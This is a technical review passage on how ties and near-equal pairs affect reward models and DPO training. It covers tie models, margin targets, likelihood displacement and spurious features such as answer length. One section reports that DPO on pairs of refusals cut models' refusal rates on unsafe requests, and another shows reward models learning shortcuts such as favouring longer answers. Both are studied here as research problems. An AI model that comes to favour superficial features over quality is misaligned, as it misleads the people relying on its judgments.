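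Both models use one number for how readily judges call a tie, and they apply it to every pair. On Chatbot Arena, Ameli and colleagues found that fits with a single ν missed the observed ties by more than 10%. Letting ν vary with the pair of chatbots being compared reduced the error about a hundredfold. For a reward model, this suggests that ties depend on something besides the score gap, such as the kind of prompt or the style of the answers.

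### Fitting tied data without a tie term

Many datasets force a choice on pairs that judges would have called ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu worked out what happens if those judges effectively flip a coin. The fitted Bradley-Terry gap d̂ then satisfies

σ(d̂) = P(A wins) + ½ P(tie),

where the probabilities on the right come from the Rao-Kupper model with the true gap. The random choices pull the result toward 50%, so the fitted gap is too small. With ν = 3, a true gap of 1 comes out as 0.77 and a gap of 4.6 as 4.10. However large the true gap, the shortfall never exceeds log[(1 + ν²)/(2ν)], which is 0.51 in this case.

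The size of this effect depends on t, the rate at which equally good answers tie. Small gaps shrink by a fraction t² under Rao-Kupper and t under Davidson. If t is 50%, they shrink by 25% under Rao-Kupper and 50% under Davidson. If t is 21%, Lee's rate for closely matched chatbots, they shrink by 4% and 21%. Lee's rate is only a rough guide to t, because two chatbots can be equal on average while most of their individual answers differ in quality.

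Dropping the ties instead leaves the expected gap unchanged under Davidson's model, because the odds among decisive votes are still e^d. Under Rao-Kupper it exaggerates the gap. For example, with ν = 3, a true gap of 1 becomes 1.47. None of these treatments changes the order of the outputs, and a uniform change of scale is easy to correct later.

Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings fits this. They turned the experts' comparisons into scores with the Elo system used in chess, and again with Davidson's model. When both methods used the same expert ratings to set the scale, they agreed on 98.5% of pairs. Without those ratings, the average difference between the two sets of scores rose from 0.157 to 0.282 on the five-point scale.

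Experiments by Liu, Ge and Zhu in 2024 modestly supported the tie term. In a simulation with a known reward function, adding it reduced the average error in the gaps by 0.021 when ν was 2 and by 0.035 when ν was 10. For existing datasets without tie labels, they devised a correction that adjusts each gap in the loss for the expected shrinkage. In a small model trained directly on Anthropic-HH pairs, the correction raised the share of held-out preferences predicted correctly from 53% to 60%. They had no human data with tie labels to test on.

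More recently, *Reward Lightning* (2026), a study of video generation, reported the opposite problem, that reward models trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss often give tied pairs sizeable gaps. It also reported that a Rao-Kupper loss with ν = 5, which assumes that equally good videos tie two-thirds of the time, kept the gaps of tied pairs near zero while preserving large gaps elsewhere. The two findings are compatible because the 2024 formula describes unlimited data, in which coin-flip labels cancel. With one label per pair they do not cancel, and overfitting can enlarge a gap far more than the missing tie term shrinks it. Explicit tie labels help in both cases because each one pulls a gap toward zero without needing an opposite vote.

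### Strength labels and distributions of scores

Judges can often say more than "tie" or "better". Meta's labelers for Llama 3 chose among "marginally better", "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". Meta then treated the top two levels as the same and discarded the rest, according to *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024).

Liu, Pan and colleagues propose turning each level into a number z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer A. The loss for one label becomes

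L(d) = −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d).

A tie has z = 0.5 and a best-fitting gap of 0. If "slightly better" is recorded as z = 0.75, its best-fitting gap is log 3, or about 1.10. Graded labels therefore give close pairs a finite target even when only one judge sees them. A plain "better" still has z = 1 and no finite target. The researchers suggest telling labelers what the words mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of the population would prefer that response.

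The method assumes only that the labels for a pair average out to the true share of people who prefer A. Suppose that share is 52%. With forced choices, each label is 1 or 0, and its variance is about 0.25. If judges instead answered "tie" (counted as 0.5) 96% of the time and "A is better" 4% of the time, the average would still be 0.52, but the variance would be 0.0096, so one such label would be as precise as 26 forced choices. This is a best case, because it requires individual judges to sense how divided other people are. Someone with a strong personal taste may choose "better" on a pair that splits the population evenly.

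Liu, Pan and colleagues show theoretically that finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting random noise. In their experiments, reward models trained on labels with five levels did better than those trained on three, and those trained on three did better than those trained on two, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data. They also replaced some clear preferences with ties while keeping the number of training pairs fixed. A moderate share of ties improved the reward model, so the benefit did not come from having more data.

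Some newer reward models change the output as well. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes one that gives each response a probability for every rating on a fixed scale, instead of a single score. A response that might deserve a 4 or an 8 can then look different from one that clearly deserves a 6. The model's chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B:

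P(A beats B) = Σ_s p_A(s) × P(rating of B < s).

Its developers report that it is 2.9% to 7.4% more accurate than earlier reward models. They also added labels for absolute quality ("good", "normal" or "bad"), which can distinguish a tie between two good answers from a tie between two bad ones. On the three benchmarks without known contamination, these labels raised average accuracy by 0.3 to 1.0 points, depending on model size.

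The distributions do not solve the problem of forced labels. If both responses are certain to get a 7, the formula gives A no chance of beating B. If A is still labeled the winner, the loss is very large, and training pushes A's ratings toward the top of the scale and B's toward the bottom. The chance that both get the same rating could serve as a tie probability, but the training loss has no tie label to compare it with.

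### The case against a tie option

Judges can call a tie without reading carefully, so tired or hurried judges have a reason to do it too often. The damage depends on what the developer does with the ties. Suppose 80% of attentive judges would prefer A, a gap of 1.39, but one judge in five calls a tie without reading. If each tie counts as half a win, A's share falls to 74% and the gap to 1.05. If the developer drops the ties, A wins 64 votes to 16 and the gap stays at 1.39. Dropping them is less safe when careless ties cluster on long or difficult prompts, because the data then underrepresent those prompts. To find careless judges, a developer can include pairs with an obvious winner and check who calls them ties. Language models can also call ties too readily. Liu, Ge and Zhu suspect that training on Qwen's labels worked less well because Qwen applied a looser standard and called four times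 as many ties as Llama.

Even careful judges can hide a real difference if they call too many ties. How many votes this costs depends on what they would have done without the option. If they would still have sensed which output was slightly better, the number of judgments needed to detect a small gap, compared with forced choice, is as follows:

| Tie rate between equals | Rao-Kupper | Davidson |
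|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.84 times as many | 1.5 times |
| 50% | 0.89 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 2.8 times | 10 times |

Under Rao-Kupper, a moderate tie rate reduces the number of judgments needed, because judges abstain when their impression is weakest and least reliable. Under Davidson, every tie loses a vote that forced choice would have recorded. But if judges who call a tie would otherwise choose at random, allowing ties is better under both models, and at a 50% tie rate forced choice needs twice as many judgments. A small trial can show whether those choices would be random, by asking judges who call a tie to choose anyway and checking whether their choices match other judges' preferences more often than chance.

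Tang and colleagues question whether a tie means that two models are equal. They used four rating systems to predict each Chatbot Arena vote from the two models' ratings at that point. Normally a tie moves the two ratings closer together. When the researchers ignored ties in the updates, prediction accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, even though they were still predicting ties. Ignoring the same number of votes at random did not improve accuracy. Ties were 37% more likely on the easiest questions and 35% more likely on the most objective ones, but almost equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart.

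This seems to contradict Lee, who found a correlation of −0.575 between a pair's tie rate and its preference margin. The many lopsided pairs in Lee's data may explain part of the discrepancy, since Tang and colleagues saw fewer draws only among the tenth of votes with the largest rating differences.

The objection is weaker for reward models, because they score answers rather than chatbots. If two chatbots both answer an easy question correctly, the draw reveals little about which chatbot is better, but it is accurate about those two answers. The concern is which requests produce the tie labels. In the data of Tang and colleagues, users called fewer draws on the most subjective requests, possibly because creative work provokes stronger reactions. A decisive vote on such a request may express one person's taste, and an even split may hide groups with opposite preferences. A reward model trained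 on such data would get most of its ties from simple factual questions, while many near-ties in creative writing would still be labeled as wins and losses.

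## Optimizing directly on pairs that are nearly equal

DPO has no reward model to average out conflicting labels. For each labeled pair, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

β × σ(−d) × [∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x)],

where d is the reward margin, y_w the winner and y_l the loser. The factor σ(−d) starts at one half for every pair, whatever the true difference in quality, and it falls slowly. To halve it, the margin has to reach 1.1. With β at 0.1, the likelihood of the winner relative to the loser must by then have grown 59,000-fold. Rafailov and colleagues found the factor useful, because the model could degenerate when they left it out. But it tracks the policy's progress on a label, and the label may be little better than a coin toss.

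Updates can differ in size even when the factors are equal, because the bracket also varies. If the model represents two outputs in nearly the same way, their gradients almost cancel. *When Distance Distracts*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that reward models often get very weak updates from pairs with similar internal representations, even when they rank those pairs wrongly. Such pairs can still differ clearly in quality, as when two solutions to an equation differ in a single digit and only one is right. But two equally good essays on different themes have very different representations, so an arbitrary verdict between them can produce a large update. The paper's remedy strengthens the updates on pairs with similar representations. It improved reward models by over 5% on a set of reasoning tests that contains many fine distinctions.

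### The margin that a preference warrants

If a share p of judges prefers A to B, the ideal margin is log[p/(1 − p)], the log-odds of the preference, just like the best-fitting gap in a reward model. In DPO, however, the margin is β times the logarithm of a change in likelihoods, so the ratio π(A|x)/π(B|x) should differ from its value under the reference model by a factor of

[p/(1 − p)]^(1/β).

Chen and colleagues give the same formula for the ratio. Their formula for the margin has an extra factor of β, apparently by mistake.

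With β at 0.1, a preference of 52 to 48 justifies a 2.2-fold change in the likelihood ratio. Training on a single label as if it were certain pushes the ratio to change without limit. When the margin reaches 0.08, the correct value for this pair, the push is still 96% as strong as it was at the start. Raising β reduces any finite target change, but the target for a label treated as certain remains infinite.

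### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues criticized DPO on this ground in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). According to the summary in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), they claim that DPO overfits when preferences are certain or nearly certain, and then ignores the KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports that they attribute this to DPO's removal of the separately trained reward model, which restrains the policy in practice.

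Their alternative, Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), maximizes the chance that the policy's output beats one from a fixed comparison policy, minus τ times the KL divergence. A chance of winning cannot exceed 1, whereas log-odds can grow without limit. The loss for one pair is

L_IPO = (h − 1/(2τ))²,

where h is the DPO margin without the factor β. Training therefore aims at a fixed h and pulls back if the policy overshoots. When judges disagree, their labels average out to a target of (2p − 1)/(2τ). The two methods then ask for the following changes in the likelihood ratio:

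| Judges preferring A | DPO, β = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 2.2-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 75% | 59,000-fold | 12-fold |
| 99% | 9 × 10¹⁹-fold | 134-fold |
| 100%, or a single label | Unlimited | 148-fold |

The larger factors are less extreme than they look, because the likelihood of a text is a product over its tokens. A 59,000-fold change over 200 tokens is less than 6% per token. The important difference is in the last row. According to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also showed in a small artificial choice problem that DPO could overfit where IPO did not.

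IPO limits the effect of one forced label, but when each pair has only one label, it treats a near-tie the same as a clear preference. The 52–48 pair and a unanimous pair get the same 148-fold target and the same initial push. To treat them differently, a method needs information beyond that label.

### Adding tied pairs to the training data

Chen and colleagues studied how near-ties affect DPO by constructing them. For translation, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 English versions of each sentence in a Chinese test set, then ranked the versions with BLEURT, a program that scores translations against a human reference. The best and worst versions formed a clear pair. The two different versions with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one treated as the winner. This produced about 16,000 clear and tied pairs, and a French–English set produced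 about 800.

For summarization, they used the OpenAI comparisons of Reddit summaries, which do not mark ties. They first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO on all the comparisons. Then they treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as a tie, which gave about 14,000 tied pairs, or 15% of the total.

On all three tasks, ordinary DPO produced its best policies from clear pairs alone, and adding the tied pairs lowered scores at nearly every level of KL divergence. The ties also kept the policy closer to the reference model. This fits the formula for the ideal margin, in which a pair with p at one half should leave the likelihood ratio unchanged. In the Chinese experiment, the margins on tied pairs stayed near zero during training, probably because their arbitrary labels contradicted one another. But the margins on clear pairs also grew much less than they did without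 the ties.

DPO-RK and DPO-D use the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models, respectively, in the DPO loss. At the start of training, a near-tie labeled as a tie has a weight of zero, compared with one half under DPO. If the margin later drifts either way, the tie label pulls it back toward zero.

With the tied pairs included, both variants scored about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone, and they did so at a lower KL divergence. The tie labels thus undid the damage from the extra pairs, but they did not raise the best scores above those that DPO reached without them. A clearer benefit appeared in the margins on new Chinese–English pairs, shown here for β = 0.1 as the mean and standard deviation:

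| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| DPO-D, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

The margins for DPO trained on clear pairs average 0.7 because very large margins in opposite directions mostly cancel out. A margin of 13.2 implies a preference of more than 99.999%. This policy never trained on a tie, yet it strongly favored one side of most tied pairs. Discarding near-ties from the data therefore does not make a policy indifferent between equals, because the policy applies what it learned from clear pairs to tied ones.

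DPO-RK was also better at recognizing ties. When Chen and colleagues used the Rao-Kupper formula to classify new pairs by their margins, DPO-RK identified 72% of ties, compared with 33% for DPO trained on clear pairs. But it correctly classified only 75% of clear pairs, compared with 87% for DPO.

### Inferring ties during training

DPO-RK and DPO-D need tie labels, which most preference datasets lack. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, August 2026) proposes inferring the missing labels from the policy's own margins. The method treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: the label is right, the label is reversed, or the pair is a tie.

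At each step, the algorithm subtracts a running average from the pair's margin and divides by a running standard deviation. A high result counts as evidence that the label is right, a low one that it is reversed, and one near zero that the pair is a tie. The algorithm turns this evidence into three weights that sum to one and uses them to mix three losses:

- −log σ(d), the ordinary DPO loss
- −log σ(−d), the DPO loss with the label reversed
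- log(1 + e^|d|), which pulls the margin toward zero

Training starts with plain DPO, and the mixture takes over gradually, mainly on pairs where one case clearly dominates.

With a reward model as the judge, PLC-DPO won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and the next-best method won 55.5%. In a smaller check on a 7-billion-parameter model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred PLC-DPO's answers 56.75% of the time on one benchmark and 61.25% on another.

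Cho and colleagues also tested ties directly by replacing up to 30% of the training pairs with pairs that had exactly equal scores. PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 to 18.5 points. At 30% ties, PLC-DPO won 68.5% of comparisons, compared with 51.6% for RE-PO, a method that treats every label as either correct or reversed. Part of the growing lead may reflect damage to DPO, since the DPO baseline was also trained on the tied pairs.

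It is less clear that recognizing ties explains these results. In an experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and no added ties, removing the tie case lowered the average win rate only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversed case lowered it to 51.6%. A model trained on the original data also barely distinguished the injected ties, giving them an average tie weight of 0.094, compared with 0.084 for other pairs. The weight for a reversed label differed more, averaging 0.194 for injected ties and 0.127 for other pairs. Mixing in the reversed loss weakens the training update from a doubtful pair, so the method can protect against ties without identifying them.

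A likely reason for the weak detection is that the method looks for ties among small margins, while Chen and colleagues found that DPO can develop huge margins on tied pairs. The tie weight follows human judgment to some degree. On MultiPref, a dataset with several human verdicts per pair, it averaged 0.081 when people agreed, 0.090 when they split and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie.

### Asking for larger margins when preferences are stronger

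If the labels record how strong each preference is, a developer can also require a larger margin m for stronger preferences and train with the loss −log σ(d − m). DPO-RK uses the same loss for wins, but with one fixed m.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, published in September, add a scale q for each prompt. They tested two designs, which feed different quantities into the σ of the loss:

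- whole-residual: (d − m)/q
- advantage-only: d/q − m

In the whole-residual design, the policy must reach the same margin on every prompt, but a large q weakens the push toward it. In the advantage-only design, a large q also raises the margin the policy must reach.

Most prompts have only one comparison, too few to estimate a separate scale for each prompt. Khorasani and colleagues therefore divided the prompts into five parts and trained five trial policies, each on four of the parts. A small network then learned to predict q from features of the prompt, using each trial policy's margins on the part that policy had not seen. A margin below the required one favors a larger q, and a margin above it favors a smaller q. The network keeps q between 0.5 and 2. They acknowledge that a large q may reflect uncertain judges, a hard task or some other error of the trial policies.

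Their best method also divides each response's log-likelihood change by its number of tokens, so that length does not inflate the margin. On 800 prompts from HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, the 8-billion-parameter policies had these win rates against DPO, according to a reward model:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Required margins only | 54.8% |
| Required margins and learned scale (whole-residual) | 55.8% |
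| Required margins and length normalization | 56.6% |
| All three | 65.3% |

SimPO, an existing method with length normalization, reached 58.9%. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The length-corrected win rates were 21.6% for the full method, 17.8% for the version without the learned scale and 16.4% for DPO. Each main result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not fully retune the competing methods.

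These designs still train the model to separate near-ties, because the data have no tie category and even the weakest preference has a positive required margin. With q = 1, a required margin of 1 would give a pair a weight of 0.73 at the start of training, compared with 0.5 in DPO. A required margin of 3 would give it 0.95. The scale q can make a larger difference. In the whole-residual design, a pair with a required margin of 1 has an initial weight of 0.31 at q = 2 and 1.76 at q = 0.5. Near-ties therefore get a low weight only if they fall on prompts with a large q.

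New variants of DPO have also done poorly in independent comparisons. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a study by Li in which none of 20 variants beat the original DPO after a correction for the number of tests.

### Dropping close pairs

A simpler approach is to drop close pairs, as Meta reported doing for Llama 3. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Alibaba's Qwen2 sampled several responses to each prompt and had a reward model pick the best and worst for DPO. Both reports date from 2024. Chen and colleagues' own results support the practice, since ordinary DPO did best without the tied pairs. Dropping them also requires no new loss function. But it wastes judgments that someone has paid for, and it leaves the policy with the large margins between equally good outputs that appeared in the translation experiment. Another weakness of selecting extremes is that the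 highest and lowest of many noisy scores often have the largest errors.

The result also depends on what the developer means by a close pair. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, filtered by likelihood instead of quality. They set aside pairs whose two responses had similar likelihoods under the reference model, within a factor of about 20. After training DPO on the rest, they used the set-aside pairs in a method called ComPO. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks which of them make the winners more likely and the losers less likely. It then moves the weights in the average direction of the successful changes. Length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were:

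| Starting model | DPO, all pairs | DPO, close pairs dropped | Close pairs used in ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 23.9% | 26.2% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 32.9% | 35.8% |

Dropping the pairs made almost no difference, and using them in ComPO added between one and three points. With Mistral-7B Instruct, however, ComPO scored 10.5% on the Arena-Hard benchmark, compared with 14.4% for DPO on all pairs. The researchers conclude that a likelihood gap is an imperfect guide to whether a pair is ambiguous. A good answer and a bad one can be equally likely, and two equally good answers can differ greatly in likelihood simply because one is longer.

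### When both outputs become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-likelihoods. The loss can therefore fall while both outputs become less likely, as long as the loser's log-likelihood drops more, and the lost probability then goes to other outputs. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement and trace it to pairs whose outputs the model represents similarly.

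They demonstrated it with single-word answers. After they trained OLMo-1B, a small language model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model represents words by two numbers, one for agreement and one for emphasis: "No" is (−1, 0), "Never" is (−1.2, 1) and "Yes" is (1, 0). Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves its internal state along their difference, (0.2, −1). The negativity the two words share cancels out in that difference, which points slightly toward agreement because "Never" is the more negative word. With the word vectors held fixed, each word's score changes in proportion to its dot product with that difference, which is −0.2 for "No", −1.24 for "Never" and +0.2 for "Yes". "No" gains on "Never", as intended, but "Yes" gains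 on both, so "No" becomes less likely if "Never" was already much rarer than "Yes".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure, the CHES score. It uses the sum of the model's internal vectors over all positions in a response, H_w for the winner and H_l for the loser:

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. They trained three models on groups of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its winners fell, while winners in the lowest-scoring groups became more likely. The number of edits needed to turn one text into the other did not predict the effect, so a developer cannot find the harmful pairs just by looking for similar wording.

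Their main experiment in effect tested forced choices between equals. They wanted to make two chatbots refuse unsafe requests more reliably, so they sampled two responses to each request and labeled refusals as better than compliant responses. For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the winner. Although no pair favored complying over refusing, DPO training reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Picking winners at random gave similar results.

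Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate instead. Keeping up to 15% of pairs gave similar results, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate. Adding a loss term that rewards the winner's likelihood also prevented the decline, though filtering raised refusals more. Both models were small and were trained only for refusal. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often works well for general instruction following, where displaced probability may go to equally good answers.

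Later work confirms that the effect is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it and looks for alternatives to the KL penalty that would prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) found it in a 410-million-parameter model trained on Anthropic-HH, where outputs that were already unlikely lost the most likelihood. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, a term that rewards the winner's likelihood largely suppressed the decline.

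IPO does not solve this problem. Its target also concerns only the difference between the two outputs, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well. DPO-RK and DPO-D might avoid it for pairs of equally good refusals, because a tie label produces no gradient while the margin is zero, but every pair in the refusal experiment had a winner.

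## What a model comes to value when equals are ranked

When a judge has to choose between equally good answers, random errors cancel out over many pairs, but a slight preference for longer answers does not. That preference is then the only consistent signal in the labels, so the model learns to treat length as part of quality.

The lean can also come from how a developer builds the pairs. One cheap method takes every preferred answer from one model and every rejected answer from a weaker one, so any habit of the first model predicts which answer is preferred. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026) reports that DPO's margins and accuracy rose during training on such pairs without a matching improvement in the policy. The paper attributes this to systematic differences between the two models beyond the intended one.

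### One relevant feature and one irrelevant one

Take a reward model that knows only two things about an answer:

score = a × quality + b × length.

It trains on 100 clear pairs whose answers differ by one point of quality and one unit of length. In half of them the better answer is also the longer one, and judges choose it 90% of the time. In the other half the better answer is shorter, and they choose it 80% of the time. The Bradley-Terry fit solves

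a + b = log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

a − b = log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39,

which gives a = 1.79 and b = 0.41. An answer 4.5 units longer then outscores one that is a full point better.

The example also includes pairs of equal quality that differ by one unit of length. When forced to choose, the same judges pick the longer answer 60% of the time. The developer can instead record these pairs as ties by letting each answer win half the time.

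| Training data | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Extra length that offsets one point of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear pairs | 1.79 | 0.41 | 4.4 units |
| Plus 100 equal pairs, forced choices | 1.79 | 0.41 | 4.4 units |
| Plus 100 equal pairs, half a win each | 1.74 | 0.13 | 13 units |
| Plus 1,000 equal pairs, half a win each | 1.73 | 0.02 | about 90 units |

Forced choices between equally good answers confirm the judges' bias about length, and a model trained only on such pairs would learn nothing else. If the same pairs are recorded as ties, they are evidence that length doesn't matter, and they leave the weight the model puts on quality almost unchanged.

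### Learning the wrong feature from correct labels

A model can learn to value length even from a judge who ignores it. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyzed DPO for a policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, some relevant to quality and some not. Let μ be the average difference in features between winner and loser, and Σ the average product of each pair of those differences. While margins are small, training moves the weights toward the solution of

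Σ × weights = (2/β) × μ.

An irrelevant feature can gain weight either because winners have more of it on average or because it varies together with a relevant feature. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove either cause.

By the same approximation, the DPO loss for small margins is about (d − 2)²/8 plus a constant, so training pulls near-ties toward the same margin as pairs with a wide quality gap. Suppose every label is right and β is 1. The winner leads by 0.5 quality points in half the pairs and by 1.5 in the rest. In both halves, the winner is one unit longer than the loser 80% of the time and one unit shorter otherwise. The solution puts a weight of 1.44 on quality and 0.34 on length, because length helps the narrow pairs reach a margin that quality alone would not give them. If every winner led by exactly one point, the weight on length would be zero. The approximation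 is rough at margins this large, so the example indicates only the direction of the effect.

The two influences can also cancel. If the model's features capture quality completely and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a model trained on unlimited data puts no weight on length. Real models' features capture quality only imperfectly, so length can still help predict the winner. This does no harm while longer answers are better on average, but it causes errors when they no longer are.

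### Using ties to teach indifference

Moya and colleagues propose tie training, which adds pairs that are equal in quality but differ in other ways, picks each winner at random, and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. On average, the random labels reduce any preference the policy already has between the tied answers. If the policy favors the longer answer by a margin of 1, a label that picks the longer answer pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.27, while a label that picks the shorter one pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. The average pull toward zero is 0.23, the same as if the tie were counted as half a win. The two pushes are equally strong once the margin reaches zero.

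In the simplest case they analyze, where the irrelevant features vary equally in all directions, the weight on those features shrinks to at most

α / [α + (1 − α)k]

of its former size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs and k is the variance of the irrelevant differences in the ties divided by their variance in the ordinary pairs. With 25% ties and k = 5, at most 38% of the weight remains.

They tested the method by training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to recommend hotels. Price, distance and rating determined a hotel's value. Building age, lobby size and other irrelevant details tracked that value closely in the training data. The tests then kept, removed or reversed this link:

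| Training data | Link kept | Link removed | Link reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| Plus ties with little irrelevant contrast | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| Plus ties with strong irrelevant contrast | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Both sets of ties were the same size, so extra data alone cannot explain the second set's advantage. But the policy trained on the second set was more accurate with the link reversed than with it removed, so it may have begun to slightly favor shabby-looking hotels.

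These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose policies got worse when they added tied pairs to ordinary DPO. The two teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested on data like the training data, where a feature that merely correlates with quality still helps. They also labeled tied translations with the scoring program instead of at random, so any bias in the program remained.

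Training on ties can preserve the biases of the judges who call them. Judges who value length will call a tie when a shorter answer is just enough better to make up for its brevity. In the example above, training on their ties would keep the exchange rate at 4.4 units per point. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the research, concedes a version of this point in its comments. If the best available check is a careful judgment of how good an answer looks, tie training can remove features that fool a hasty judge but cannot correct errors in the careful judgment.

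*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* also considers having judges look closely at near-equals and choose the better one. This takes more work, and irrelevant features are most likely to sway these choices. Another option is to build pairs in which the better answer has less of the irrelevant feature. These correct a known bias faster, but too many of them make the model averse to the feature. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) similarly uses deliberately biased pairs meant to cancel the bias in the original data, which requires careful calibration. Randomly labeled ties avoid the risk of miscalibration, but they only counteract the original bias without removing it.

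### Choosing the most useful ties

A policy learns nothing from a tie if it is already indifferent between the two outputs. In *Selective Tie Learning* (October 2026), Moya, Matlia and colleagues worked out which ties are worth adding. They first trained a policy on ordinary pairs alone, then built candidate ties by copying winning answers and changing only the irrelevant features.

Their measure of the policy's reliance on those features, E, is the average square of the part of the margin that comes from them. For a tie with margin m, the gradient of the loss, averaged over both possible labels, is

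g = (β/2) × tanh(m/2) × d,

where d is the difference in irrelevant features. The factor tanh(m/2) is zero when the policy is indifferent and approaches 1 as the margin grows. The influence of a tie is the rate at which E falls when the tie enters training with a small weight:

A = (1/N) × ⟨∇E, K⁻¹g⟩.

N is the number of ordinary pairs, ∇E is the gradient of E, and K measures how strongly the ordinary pairs resist a change in the irrelevant weights once the relevant weights have readjusted. Influence can be negative, because a correction along one feature may increase reliance on another. For small tie weights, influences are additive, so the best set of a given size consists of the ties with the highest A. Adding them ignores overlap between ties that correct the same error.

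Computing influence requires gradients and an estimate of K. Ranking ties by the size of their margins takes less computation, because it requires only running the policy and the reference model on each answer. If the feature differences follow a bell curve with the same pattern of variation as the ordinary data, a tie with margin m has an expected influence proportional to m × tanh(m/2). A tie with a margin of 4 therefore has about 31 times the expected influence of one with a margin of 0.5. PLC-DPO, which has to infer which pairs are ties, searches for them among margins near zero instead, and Cho and colleagues also count pairs on which the policy has too little evidence. When a developer already knows that two outputs are equal, a large margin between them is an error to correct.

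In a linear model with 1,000 ordinary pairs, the predicted influences had a relative error of 4.2% and the right sign for 99.8% of ties. Adding the 100 ties with the largest margins raised accuracy under reversed correlations as much as adding about 300 random ones. In a small neural network, 500 selected ties did better than 1,500 random ones.

The researchers then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on two tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 candidate ties. One was a new version of the hotel task. In the other, safe answers beat unsafe ones and usually contained more blue diamond emojis, which the ties removed. The table gives accuracy when the irrelevant features carried no information, and reliance as the average squared margin between answers that should tie:

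| Ties added | Hotels: accuracy | Hotels: reliance | Emojis: accuracy | Emojis: reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 27.38 | 71.1% | 20.69 |
| 500 at random | 85.7% | 5.12 | 77.5% | 5.15 |
| 500 by influence | 93.1% | 1.25 | 79.5% | 3.36 |
| 500 by margin | 92.9% | 1.38 | 81.3% | 2.05 |
| All 2,000 | 95.8% | 0.48 | 84.0% | 0.70 |

A reliance of 27.38 corresponds to a typical margin of about 5.2, or more than 99% confidence in one of two equally good hotels. With the correlations reversed, choosing 500 ties by margin instead of at random raised accuracy from 74.6% to 92.1% on hotels and from 59.3% to 68.4% on emojis. A single run with the larger Qwen3-4B showed the same pattern, with accuracy rising from 27.2% to 62.6% on hotels and from 63.4% to 71.1% on emojis.

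Removing a shortcut can lower accuracy where the shortcut works. With all the ties included, accuracy on data like the training data fell from 96.1% to 92.6% on the emoji task but did not fall on hotels.

Retraining the model from its original starting point gave the best results. Continuing from the policy that had already learned the shortcut worked better with 100 ties but worse with all 2,000, reaching 80.2% accuracy on reversed hotels compared with 95.3% for retraining. Reliance also rose to 32.75, above its level without ties, even though accuracy had improved. A developer who repaired an existing model this way and checked only its accuracy could wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone.

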